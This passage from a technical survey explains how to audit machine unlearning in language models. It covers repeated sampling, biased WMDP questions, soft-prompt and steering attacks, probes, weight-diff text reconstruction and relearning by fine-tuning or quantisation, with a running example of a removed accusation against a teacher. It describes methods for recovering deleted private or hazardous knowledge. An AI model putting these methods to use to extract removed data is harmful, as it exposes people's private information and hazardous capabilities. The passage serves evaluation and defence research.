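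The sampling settings matter as much as the number of answers. When Reisizadeh and colleagues let the model choose only among the most likely tokens, those making up the top 20% of the probability, extra tries revealed almost nothing new. Restricting the choice this way helps only with a hosted model, because the provider controls the settings.

### When a list of guesses is a leak

A model can also leak a secret without singling it out. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) count an attack as successful if the secret appears anywhere among $B$ candidates, where $B$ is the attack budget. They give three reasons for this rule.

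The attacker may be able to check the candidates, as with passwords. A stalker who knows all but the last six digits of Velden's phone number faces a million possibilities, but needs at most 20 calls if the model supplies 20 numbers and one is hers. An attacker may also not need to know which candidate is right, since someone can send abuse to 20 email addresses at once. Velden would also hardly accept that a developer had deleted her number if the model reliably listed it among 20 candidates.

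Patil and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. They edited the model to remove one fact at a time, then had another model reword the question about that fact and sampled GPT-J's answers. In lists of up to 20 answers, the supposedly deleted one appeared 29% of the time. Access to GPT-J's activations raised this to as much as 38%. Including rewordings in the edit protected only against those exact rewordings, unless the edit was strong enough to damage the model's knowledge of related facts.

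Some of the 29% may be luck, because the answers were single tokens such as "Spain", and a list of 20 plausible countries will sometimes include the right one. A list that includes the answer is strong evidence of a leak when a person without the model would need a far longer list, as they would to guess a phone number from a million possibilities.

### Multiple-choice questions that give away their answers

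Even if unlearning removed all of a model's knowledge of hazardous biology, the model could still score well above the 25% expected from random guessing on the WMDP biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They also showed three language models the four options without the question, and the models picked the right one 50 to 55% of the time.

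O'Brien and colleagues made two repaired versions of the set of 1,273 questions. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. Three models guessing at random would all be right on only about 20 of the 1,273 questions.

The remaining 868 questions are harder to guess, but the figures for the full set imply that the three models would still score about 34%, 29% and 27% without reading them. The filtered models' scores of 34 to 35% on this version may therefore not reflect any knowledge of the subject.

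The second version has 1,076 questions and doesn't show the model the answer options. A program separately calculates the probability the model gives each answer, corrects for length and picks the answer that scores highest. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "both A and C" as an option. This version prevents the model from comparing the options, but the tester needs the model's token probabilities, which many hosted services don't provide. A tester who sees only text can instead ask for an answer in the model's own words and judge its meaning.

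Repeated sampling makes multiple-choice tests less reliable. With four options, ten random picks include the right one 94% of the time, so a score that rises with more samples means nothing unless it is corrected for chance. Scoring only the chosen letter can also miss hazardous knowledge, because a model may pick the wrong option and then reveal the knowledge in its explanation. A score near 25% may only mean that unlearning broke the model's ability to choose. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it more than 90% of the time.

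### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose the tester draws 300 prompts at random from those that users send about Lindenhof School, and none of the answers accuses Velden. If the true leak rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The model could therefore still accuse her in up to about 1% of its answers, or 1,000 times in 100,000 conversations. When no answers leak, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives approximately this limit, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean answers. Scholten and colleagues use a more general calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also works when some answers leak. One leak in 300 answers raises the limit to about 1.6%.

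The calculation requires independent draws from the prompts that matter. If the tester samples 300 answers to a single prompt, the limit applies only to that prompt, as Scholten and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose instead that the tester uses ten variants of each of 30 templates, and the variants of a template always succeed or fail together. The 300 prompts then provide only 30 independent observations, and the limit is about 9.5%.

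Adversarial prompts violate the assumption because an attacker reads each reply, changes the prompt accordingly and keeps whatever works. Suppose one wording in 100,000 makes the model accuse Velden every time. A random sample of 300 wordings would miss it 99.7% of the time, but an attacker may find it, and anyone can reuse it once it is public. Testers can therefore report a leak rate for ordinary use, but for attacks it is more honest to report what they tried, how long they spent and how much they knew about the model.

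### What a pass supports

Passing the test is evidence that people who ask similar questions, in the same languages and at the same settings, will rarely see the accusation. If the tester used adversarial prompts, passing is also evidence that those particular attacks failed.

Passing this test does not show that the accusation is gone from the weights, because an unchanged model behind a good filter could give the same answers. An attacker with the weights can also try to recover the accusation by fine-tuning the model or searching for input vectors that correspond to no real words. Outsiders may also be able to discover what the developer removed, even if the model passes. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) found that the usual forgetting scores don't predict whether they can.

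A model's answers can also mislead about how precisely unlearning changed it. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured how sensitive a model's loss is to each of its main weights, before and after unlearning. They did this for text about the forgotten subject, text about related subjects and general text, using 12 unlearning methods on up to four models.

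On WMDP, NPO reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 29.4% of its original value on hazardous questions and by 16.4% on related ones, so it seemed to target the hazardous knowledge fairly well. But the change inside the model was smaller for hazardous text (6.1%) than for related text (12.2%). Across the 12 methods tested on this model, the behavioural and internal measures of precision were almost unrelated (correlation −0.13).

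With only twelve methods, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.65 and 0.48, so the result does not establish that there is no relationship. The internal measure detects change but does not show whether knowledge is gone, so Ataee and Triantafillou recommend using it to choose which models need further testing. It also requires access to the weights.

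## Testing removal through embeddings and activations

An auditor with access to a model's weights can feed the model input vectors that match no word, read the activations in its middle layers, or compare the weights from before and after unlearning. These tests can reveal knowledge that never appears in the model's answers. But some of them can also introduce that knowledge themselves, so a recovered answer doesn't always come from knowledge left in the model.

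### Fitting vectors to a question

In an embedding-space attack, the auditor keeps the weights fixed and appends one or more free vectors, called a soft prompt, to the embeddings of a question. The auditor also chooses an affirmative opening for the answer, such as "Sure, the answer is". Gradient steps adjust the vectors until the model gives that opening a high probability, and the auditor then lets the model continue. Schwinn and colleagues used the update

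$$e \leftarrow e - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_e\, \ell(\text{opening} \mid \text{question}, e)\big).$$

Here $e$ is the soft prompt, $\ell$ is the loss on the opening, and $\alpha$ is 0.001. The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step moves every number in the vectors up or down by 0.001. In the Velden case, the question could be "Who took the money from Lindenhof School?" and the opening could be "The person who took the money was". A model that has learned to avoid a subject may stop avoiding it once it has started to answer.

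An auditor has to fit an individual soft prompt for each question. To fit a universal soft prompt, the auditor minimises the average loss over many questions at once. The auditor can also append the universal prompt to questions that were not used in the fitting.

In early 2024, the only publicly available unlearned language model was the Harry Potter model by Eldan and Russinovich. Schwinn and colleagues attacked it with their 55 questions. GPT-4 wrote the openings, and the researchers checked that none leaked the answer. The table shows how many questions the model answered correctly at least once in each test.

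| Model and test | Tries per question | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, plain question | 1 | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, plain question | 1 | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, random sampling | 100 | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, best individual soft prompts | 100 steps, all layers | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, best universal soft prompt | 100 steps, all layers | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, soft prompts and sampling | More than 100 | 38.2% |

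The last figure is higher than the original model's score, but that doesn't mean the attack restored everything the model had known. The original model had one try at each question. The attacked model had a try after each of 100 steps at each of its 32 layers, up to 3,200 in all, and one correct answer was enough. Sampling without any vectors already found 27.8%. Once the attack had produced the chosen opening, a single answer was right 9.7% of the time on average, compared with 3.6% for sampling. The vectors did bring out extra knowledge, but 9.7% is a fairer figure to compare with the original model's 34.5%.

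### Can a soft prompt supply the answer?

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that these attacks are too powerful to be useful as audits. They fitted the vectors to make the model write the answer rather than a neutral opening, and counted how many vectors this took. If unlearning had worked, producing the answer should have taken more vectors than before.

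On TOFU, the attack needed an average of 3.07 vectors to draw facts about invented authors from a Llama 2 model that had never trained on them and so could not have learned those facts. It needed 2.95 for the model that had trained on them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 for the models that had unlearned them. None of these differences was statistically significant. A single vector could also make a model write 150 random characters, and ten vectors could make it write more than 400.

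A calculation shows why this is possible. A vector in these models has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, they can hold

$$4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536 \text{ bits}.$$

Chen and colleagues drew their random characters from a set of 94 printable characters, so each carries $\log_2 94 \approx 6.55$ bits, and 150 of them need about 983 bits. One vector can hold roughly 67 times as much. Fitting the vector can therefore store the answer in it, and the model only has to decode it.

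This criticism is decisive against any audit that fits vectors to the answer. Ren and colleagues repeat it in their survey and compare the attack to an extreme form of prompt tuning, which adapts a model by training only its input vectors. But the criticism is much weaker against the attack on the Harry Potter model, because the fitting never used the answers. A vector fitted to "Sure, the answer is" can't contain the name of Harry's godfather, so the name must come from the weights or a lucky guess.

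An auditor who checks thousands of candidates and counts any hit can still succeed by luck. Picking the right answer out of 3,200 candidates provides up to $\log_2 3{,}200 \approx 12$ bits. That could be enough to find a common first name, but not a nine-digit identity number, which takes about 30 bits. Schwinn and colleagues did not run their attack on a model that had never learned the facts, so they couldn't measure how many hits came from guessing. They also lacked this control in their TOFU experiment, in which soft prompts raised the overlap between the unlearned models' answers and the correct ones from below 0.3 to about 0.5.

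A sound audit would therefore work like this:

1. The auditor chooses openings that contain no part of the answer. Even a partial answer could be enough to give the rest away.
2. The auditor fits a universal soft prompt on some questions and counts only the answers to others. When Schwinn and colleagues fitted one on a quarter of their questions, it found 28.6% of the answers to the rest.
3. The auditor fixes the number of vectors and tries in advance. A low limit costs little, since one vector worked better than 20 in the Harry Potter tests. It isn't enough by itself, because a single vector can hold a short paragraph.
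4. The auditor repeats the whole procedure, including the fitting, on a model that never saw the fact. Only the difference between the two models is evidence of a leak.

Testers can also give the model the same opening in words, without any vectors, to see how much the opening achieves alone. In Velden's case, the control model should be trained on text about who works at Lindenhof School but not on the accusation. If the control model names her in 5 of 100 tries and the unlearned model does so in 30, the accusation has probably survived. If both name her 30 times, they may just be naming someone on the staff.

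### Reading scores and middle layers

An auditor can test removal without fitting anything by looking at the scores the model gives to every possible next token. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then made it unlearn some of them. After one version of gradient ascent, the model answered postcode questions with nonsense.

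The researchers then considered only letters and digits, and at each position picked the one to which the model gave the lowest probability. This recovered up to 97% of the forgotten postcodes. Gradient ascent had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the ranking, where they were as easy to identify as they would have been at the top. Luck can't explain this result, because a Canadian postcode has about 17.6 million possible combinations of letters and digits. The criticism of soft prompts doesn't apply either, because the auditor only needs to know the format of a postcode.

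Middle-layer decoding looks for an answer that forms inside the model but disappears before the output. The simplest version applies the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores, to the activations from a middle layer. Schwinn and colleagues included this in their attack. Decoding all layers instead of only the last raised their best result from 25.5% to 30.9%, or three more questions out of 55. The first 16 layers contributed nothing.

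The final step is designed for activations from the last layer, so it may give misleading scores for earlier ones, especially after unlearning has shifted them. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) correct for this by estimating how a change at a middle layer usually affects a later one. Their method, J-Access, multiplies the activations by that estimate before turning them into token scores. They then ask TOFU questions that point to an author without giving the author's name. The name counts as accessible if the model's answer omits it but part of the name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the middle layers.

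They compare the share of such questions, $A$, with the shares for the original model and for one never trained on the authors:

$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{never trained}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{never trained}}}.$$

For example, if the name is accessible on 62% of questions in the unlearned model, 80% in the original and 20% in the never-trained one, the score is (62 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 0.7. A score of 0 would mean that the name is as accessible in the unlearned model as in the one that never learned about the authors.

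Song and colleagues tested 398 public models made with eight unlearning methods. In 85% of them, the author's name was more accessible than in the never-trained model, and in 73% the difference was significant. The median score was 0.69 overall, but medians for individual methods ranged from 0.00 for NPO to 1.00 for a method that trains models to say they don't know. This is stronger evidence than most soft-prompt results because the test includes the right control and fits nothing to the answers. But the main test looks for an author's name, so it doesn't show which other facts remain. The score also predicted which models would recover more knowledge after further training, but not which facts would return.

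### Training probes

A probe is trained to read the activations, so it is more sensitive than a fixed method but may also learn the answers itself. When Li and colleagues introduced RMU, they trained simple probes to pick the right option in WMDP questions and found little hazardous knowledge after unlearning. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, instead trained probes that write whole answers. For each layer, they trained a copy of the model's final step on 80% of the questions about the forgotten material and tested it on the other 20%.

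A model unlearned with NPO was asked when Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, a detail from a BBC news article. It answered 2004, but a probe three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005. On the hazardous biology questions, the probes recovered a lot of content from models whose answers contained almost none. RMU did worse than NPO on this test, although it had the better multiple-choice score.

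These probes are large. For Llama 2 7B, the final step alone has about 131 million numbers, one for each combination of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 activations. Testing on new questions stops a probe from repeating memorised answers, but a probe trained on 16 of the 20 answers about a TOFU author may still be able to predict some of the other four from those. The main results don't include the same probes on a model that never learned the facts, so it's unclear how much of the probes' success came from facts stored in the model and how much from related answers seen in training.

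*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) does include that control. Its probes are used for a simpler task, predicting whether a text belonged to the forget set from the activations before and after unlearning. The paper measures residual knowledge as the information that both sets of activations provide about this yes-or-no question, which can be at most one bit. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, it was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 for a model retrained without the forget set.

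The test shows that traces of the forgotten texts remain, but recognising a text is much easier than stating the facts in it. The test also ranks RMU best, although RMU's median J-Access score of 0.88 was one of the highest. The rankings can differ because this test measures whether a text looks familiar, while J-Access measures whether a name can be read. An auditor should therefore choose the test closest to the actual harm. For Velden, that means testing for the accusation rather than for traces of texts about her.

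Training a model to pass such a test can make knowledge harder for the test to detect without removing it. When Song and colleagues trained against J-Access, the score fell, but more knowledge returned after further training. Reisizadeh and colleagues had a better result when they kept updating their probes while the model learned to defeat them. After further training on part of the forget set, their model reproduced less of the memorized news text than one unlearned with NPO (a score of 26.8 compared with 41.5). The two did equally well on TOFU. A developer who trains against one test should use a different one to judge the result.

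### Steering towards the forgotten subject

Activation steering can make a model less toxic, but Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues used it to recover forgotten answers in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* (2024). For each question, they made several anonymous versions, with ordinary names in place of those from the books. The steering vector at a layer is the difference between the activations for the original question, $Q$, and the average for its $N$ anonymous versions:

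$$s = a(Q) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a(Q_n).$$

Subtracting the average removes what the questions have in common, such as asking who someone's best friend is, and should leave a direction towards Harry Potter. The researchers added a multiple of this vector while the model chose the first token of its answer. They sampled 2,000 answers per question and treated the most frequent word as the most likely answer, so they didn't need to know the correct answer in advance.

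The test used 62 questions that the original model could answer easily. Word frequency distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.98 in the original model, 0.75 in the unlearned model, and 0.92 after steering, where 0.5 is chance. The correct answer had often become the most common one, so an attacker could pick it out of the list.

The method failed on obscure facts. On 40 questions about two TOFU authors, steering almost never made the correct answers more frequent and sometimes made them rarer. It also failed on 20 single facts that an editing method had replaced with false ones. Steering made the false answer less likely but did not bring back the true one.

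Seyitoğlu and colleagues suggest that a model can reach a fact about Harry Potter by many routes, such as his school, friends and adventures, so steering can restore some of those routes. A TOFU author's birthplace may depend on a single sentence. This explanation is plausible, but the three experiments also used different models and unlearning methods, so the obscurity of the facts may not be the only reason the results differed. Failure to recover an accusation against a little-known teacher through steering is therefore weak evidence that the accusation is gone.

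Another method, activation stitching, replaces some of the unlearned model's activations with those of the original model. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that this brought back the forgotten knowledge in every model tested, but warns that the original model's activations may have supplied it. A soft prompt fitted to the answer may also supply the knowledge. Steering with a vector from the unlearned model's own activations avoids this problem.

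### Comparing the model before and after

Someone who has both versions of a model may be able to reconstruct the deleted text without knowing anything about it. *TRACE* (2026) describes such an attack, which exploits the fact that training on a text mainly changes the embeddings of the tokens it contains:

1. A program compares the two versions' embeddings and lists the tokens whose vectors changed. These make up the likely vocabulary of the deleted text.
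2. It starts with tokens that could begin a sentence and extends each of them with tokens from the list.
3. It scores every sequence and keeps the best, then repeats the process until the sentences are complete.

The score favours text that the old model finds natural and the new one finds surprising. If $P$ is the perplexity, which is higher for more surprising text, the score is

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{old}}}{(P_{\text{old}})^{A}},$$

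where $A$ grows with the length of the text. The made-up numbers below use $A = 2$.

| Text | Old perplexity | New perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted sentence | 2 | 16 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary sentence | 10 | 11 | 0.01 |
| Random words | 500 | 520 | 0.00008 |

After gradient ascent on eight TOFU texts at a time in Llama 2 7B, the attack recovered every word, in order, of 95% of the texts. With 128 texts at a time, it recovered 71%. When the attack ranked sequences by the old model's perplexity alone, it recovered only 29% in the eight-text test, so most of its success came from comparing the model versions.

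The attack compares the old and unlearned models to find where to look for the removed text. The old model still contains that text, so recovering it doesn't show that the unlearned model does too. A control supports this explanation. In a test on news articles with a smaller model, the attack recovered 51% of the texts after NPO, but only 5% when the new version had been retrained from the start without them. With access only to both versions' token probabilities, it still recovered 27.5% after NPO.

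These models had made several passes over the texts before unlearning, and recovery improved with more passes. A sentence that a large model saw once in pretraining would probably be much harder to reconstruct. Adding noise during unlearning as a defence made the attack less successful but also weakened the unlearning. Further training on other text reduced recovery but did not prevent it.

A provider that keeps a copy of the original model, for example to process later removal requests together, should therefore restrict access to it as strictly as access to the deleted documents. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this because people have already downloaded the old version. Publishing a corrected version could then reveal both the accusation against Velden and that someone wanted it removed.

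## Testing removal by retraining the model

An auditor who has the weights can also train the model a little further and see whether the forgotten knowledge returns. If it does, the auditor still has to work out where it came from. Suppose the auditor fine-tunes the unlearned model on ten articles about the theft at Lindenhof School, and the model then calls Marta Velden a thief again. If one of those articles accused her, a model with no trace of the accusation would have learned it too, so the result doesn't show whether the fine-tuning uncovered an old association or created a new one.

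Researchers have often tested removal by retraining the model and counting the training steps or examples it needs before the knowledge returns. A quick return suggests that unlearning only hid the knowledge. Deeb and Roger object that this count has no reliable baseline, and that an unlearning method could score well just by slowing fine-tuning.

### Splitting the facts into T and V

Their own test retrains the model on some of the forgotten facts and tests it on others:

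1. The developer collects facts that the model knows, chosen so that some of them don't help anyone guess the rest.
2. A program divides them at random into a training set, T, and a validation set, V.
3. The developer makes the model unlearn both sets.
4. The auditor fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and tests it on V.

Fine-tuning on T can't teach the model the facts in V. But if unlearning mainly trained the model to avoid a whole class of answers, fine-tuning on T can reverse that avoidance, and the model then gives the facts in V again.

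The test is a practical substitute for a stricter criterion, which puts the weights standard into symbols:

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0.$$

Here $Y$ is the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The weights are $\theta$ after the original training and $U(\theta)$ after unlearning. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If it is zero, even a perfect analysis of the unlearned weights does not help choose between the two years.

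Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, but accuracy on V gives a one-sided estimate. High accuracy means that the weights still contain the information, but low accuracy may mean either that the information is gone or that the retraining was too weak to bring it out.

### What came back

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four datasets.

| Dataset | Content | How the model learned it |
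|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into subjects with little in common | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Hazardous biology and hacking questions, without close duplicates | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning |

The researchers divided each dataset into five parts of 157 facts, retrained the model on four parts (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. The three unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. In the main comparison, the model could lose no more than 5% of its accuracy on the knowledge it was meant to keep. The researchers used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so a method couldn't pass by suppressing the facts in only one format.

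They summarise the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T}}.$$

The original model is retrained in the same way because practice with multiple-choice questions may also improve its score. On the three pretraining datasets, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method.

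The formula doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 65% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores 57.2%. A model with no knowledge would score 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 38%. Counting only the scores above this 25% baseline, the unlearned model has still recovered about 80% of the original's advantage.

On the Years dataset, retraining brought back much of the forgotten knowledge even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep dropped to 25%. The need to protect other abilities therefore doesn't explain why removal failed.

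They also checked that the test detects knowledge known to be present. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and ran unlearning on the second half. The birthdays must still have been stored in the first half, but accuracy on them fell from 98% to 35%. Retraining on T raised accuracy to 83%.

The test could still miss knowledge if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, because undoing the change for one fact might not restore another. It also doesn't work for skills such as programming, since training on some tasks teaches a model to do others.

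A single accusation is also difficult to test, because V then contains only one fact. For Velden, the auditor could use other accusations that the developer removed at the same time as T, provided they are unrelated to Lindenhof School. The auditor would then compare the probability of "thief" after Velden's name with its probability after the names of people the model never accused.

### Why fine-tuned facts flatter a method

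The results were very different for Random Birthdays, the only dataset the researchers had to teach the model themselves. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%, which may be close to complete removal. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after retraining on T, so if the original model scored nearly 100%, a model that retained none of the birthdays would have a recovery rate of about 31%.

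Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. Pretraining may store a fact more deeply, partly because the fact appears in many contexts. TOFU also uses fine-tuning to teach models about its invented authors, so a removal method that does well on TOFU may fail on facts learned in pretraining.

This evidence comes from one dataset, and a small flaw in an earlier version of it changed the result. In that version, some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the forgotten information. After the researchers replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods.

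### A worked example

*Where, What, and How to Forget* introduces LOCUS, a method that looks for the parts of a model most involved in hazardous answers and changes only a small share of the weights there. The paper compares LOCUS with gradient ascent on Qwen3-8B, which answered 64.8% of the WMDP biology questions correctly before unlearning. After unlearning, the researchers used LoRA to fine-tune each model on 100 biology questions.

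| Training steps | Accuracy after gradient ascent | Accuracy after LOCUS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9% | 37.8% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 40.1% |
| 25 | 61.0% | 44.5% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 51.2% |
| 100 | 64.5% | 58.4% |

The gradient-ascent result after 25 steps can be expressed in three ways:

$$\frac{61.0}{64.8} = 94\%, \qquad \frac{61.0-25}{64.8-25} = 90\%, \qquad \frac{61.0-38.9}{64.8-38.9} = 85\%.$$

After retraining, the model's score was 94% of the original, its margin over chance was 90% of the original, and it had recovered 85% of the score it lost to unlearning. The share of the original score is the least informative measure because it was already 60% before retraining. The margin over chance better indicates how much the model can now answer. The share of the loss recovered shows how much of the unlearning the retraining reversed, but it can be high even if unlearning had barely lowered the score.

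None of these figures is a recovery rate in Deeb and Roger's sense, because the experiment doesn't compare them with the original model after the same retraining. It is also unclear whether the retraining and test questions were independent. The paper calls the 100 questions "held-out" but doesn't say they were separate from the test questions, and it describes no search for duplicates. This matters because WMDP contains pairs of questions about the same fact. To get an independent set, Deeb and Roger cut its 3,260 biology and hacking questions to 785, although they say most of the questions they dropped were probably fine.

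Overlap between the retraining and test questions could have a large effect. The test set was a fifth of the 1,273 biology questions, or about 255. If all 100 retraining questions came from it and the model memorized them, its score would rise from 38.9% to about 63% without any forgotten knowledge returning. Accuracy levelled off just below the original 64.8%, which suggests that old knowledge was returning instead. If the model had also memorized test answers, its score should have risen higher. But without a control, the experiment shows only that the attack restored the score, not that all the restored answers were already in the weights.

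### Recovery without the forgotten facts

Knowledge can also return when the retraining text contains none of it. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested this on TOFU with a 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model. They trained each unlearned model for one pass over questions about the authors it was meant to remember, those it was meant to forget, or both. The table gives extraction strength, which is 0 if the model can't complete any of an answer and approaches 1 if it needs almost no help.

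| Model | Before | Remembered authors | Forgotten authors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.264 | 0.441 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |

Training on the remembered authors did not raise the score of the control model, which had never seen the forgotten authors, so this training can't have taught the missing answers. Yet it roughly quadrupled the RMU model's score. In the direct attack, one pass over the forgotten facts raised the control model's score only to 0.081, but the RMU model's to 0.420. Most of that difference must come from what the RMU model had kept.

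The explanation starts with which weights a text can change. For a weight $W_{ij}$ that multiplies an incoming activation $x_j$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} = g_i\, x_j,$$

where $g_i$ measures how the loss responds to the layer's output. If a text leaves $x_j$ at zero, training on it can't move that weight. Unlearning that changes weights used by both sets of authors is therefore easy to disturb, because questions about the remembered authors activate the same weights and can push them back.

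Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found a similar pattern in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They identified the directions in which the activations vary most from text to text, called principal components. Unlearning mainly moved the activations along the few largest components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that movement. Changes along the smaller components lasted better. In a simplified model of training, they derive the share of a change that retraining reverses:

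$$\text{share reversed} \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance along a component, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\sigma^2 T$ is 3 for a large component, retraining reverses 95% of the change along it, but only 3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. A hundred times as many steps would reverse 95% along the smaller component too. Xiao and colleagues argue that this wouldn't happen in practice because the gradients along small components tend to cancel across texts.

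Retraining on text about an unrelated subject can also restore removed knowledge. In Deeb and Roger's MMLU experiment, the model recovered answers in one group of subjects after retraining on forgotten questions from four other groups. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which was outside the forget set, undid circuit breaking. A developer who adapts an unlearned model for customer service could therefore reverse the removal without meaning to.

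Quantising a model can test removal without any text. Storing a weight in 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values. For a group of weights ranging from −0.08 to 0.08, these values are about 0.011 apart. If unlearning moved each weight by 0.001, only about 9% of the weights would round to a different value. The other 91% would be the same in the 4-bit versions of the original and unlearned models, so much of the unlearning could vanish.

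This would explain why 4-bit quantisation brought back some of the Harry Potter knowledge that NPO had suppressed. It didn't change NPO's WMDP score, so the effect isn't universal. Quantisation uses no training data, so it can't teach the model anything. If accuracy rises well beyond what guessing could produce, the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

### Methods built to resist relearning

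Several recent methods aim to make forgotten knowledge harder to bring back, but a method that resists one attack may fail against a stronger one. Deeb and Roger tested a model protected by RepNoise, which adds noise to the activations on harmful text to make fine-tuning harder. With a wider search over learning rates and training lengths, they fine-tuned the protected model to the same accuracy as the fine-tuned original.

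**Margin calibration** is the work of Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*. The margin compares the probability of the correct token with that of its strongest rival:

$$m = \log p(\text{correct}) - \log \max_{v \neq \text{correct}} p(v).$$

They measured it at the most uncertain point of each TOFU answer. For 14 unlearning methods and three model sizes, the margin stayed above that of a model never trained on the forgotten authors in 41 of 42 cases. In the remaining case, the model had lost most of its general usefulness. Methods such as NPO stop pushing once a token has become unlikely, while the retain loss helps to keep the margin up. Yin and colleagues therefore add a loss that keeps pushing while the margin is above a reference value:

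$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\!\left(1 + e^{\kappa(m - m_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

With their setting of $\kappa = 5$, the push is at almost full strength when the margin is 1 above the reference, at half strength when it equals the reference, and below 1% of full strength when it is 1 below.

In the main attack, they fine-tuned each model on 20 forgotten questions with LoRA and tested it on other forgotten questions. Margin calibration reduced the average word overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones from 0.41 to 0.18. They also tried using 1 to 100 questions, full fine-tuning with up to 50, and soft prompts. The attacks are fairly broad, but they mostly target facts the models learned through fine-tuning on TOFU. The questions also aren't fully independent, because there are 20 about each author.

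The average score for retained ability on TOFU fell sharply, from 0.27 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on the broad MMLU exam held up better in larger models, changing by at most 0.03 for 11 of the 14 methods.

The calibrated models also overshoot. In the smallest model, the margin ended up 30.8 below the reference on average, which makes the correct token about 24 trillion times less likely, relative to its rival, than in a model that never learned the answer. This is far from zero mutual information, and an auditor might be able to find the answer by looking for a suspiciously unlikely option, as in the experiment that recovered forgotten postcodes.

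**Minor component unlearning**, by Xiao and colleagues, removes the average activation and the largest principal components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. Training then works mainly through the smaller components, and retraining reverses those changes more slowly. The researchers used the T and V test on facts from pretraining, with 80% of the forgotten facts in T. The table shows accuracy on V after retraining, using an unlearning loss that made the outputs of certain layers differ from the original ones. A gradient filter from earlier work removes the largest components from each training step.

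| Unlearning | Hacking | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model, no retraining) | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Basic method | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| With minor components | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| With the gradient filter | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| With both | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

The combination brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing and hardly changed the model's MMLU score. These are the most encouraging results among the new methods because the test covered facts learned in pretraining and used a large set of facts for retraining. But most of the improvement came from the gradient filter, and minor components alone helped only a little.

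The simplified formula also predicts that resistance depends on the length of the attack, so the result needs repeating with much longer retraining. Xiao and colleagues leave quantisation and adversarial prompts to future work.

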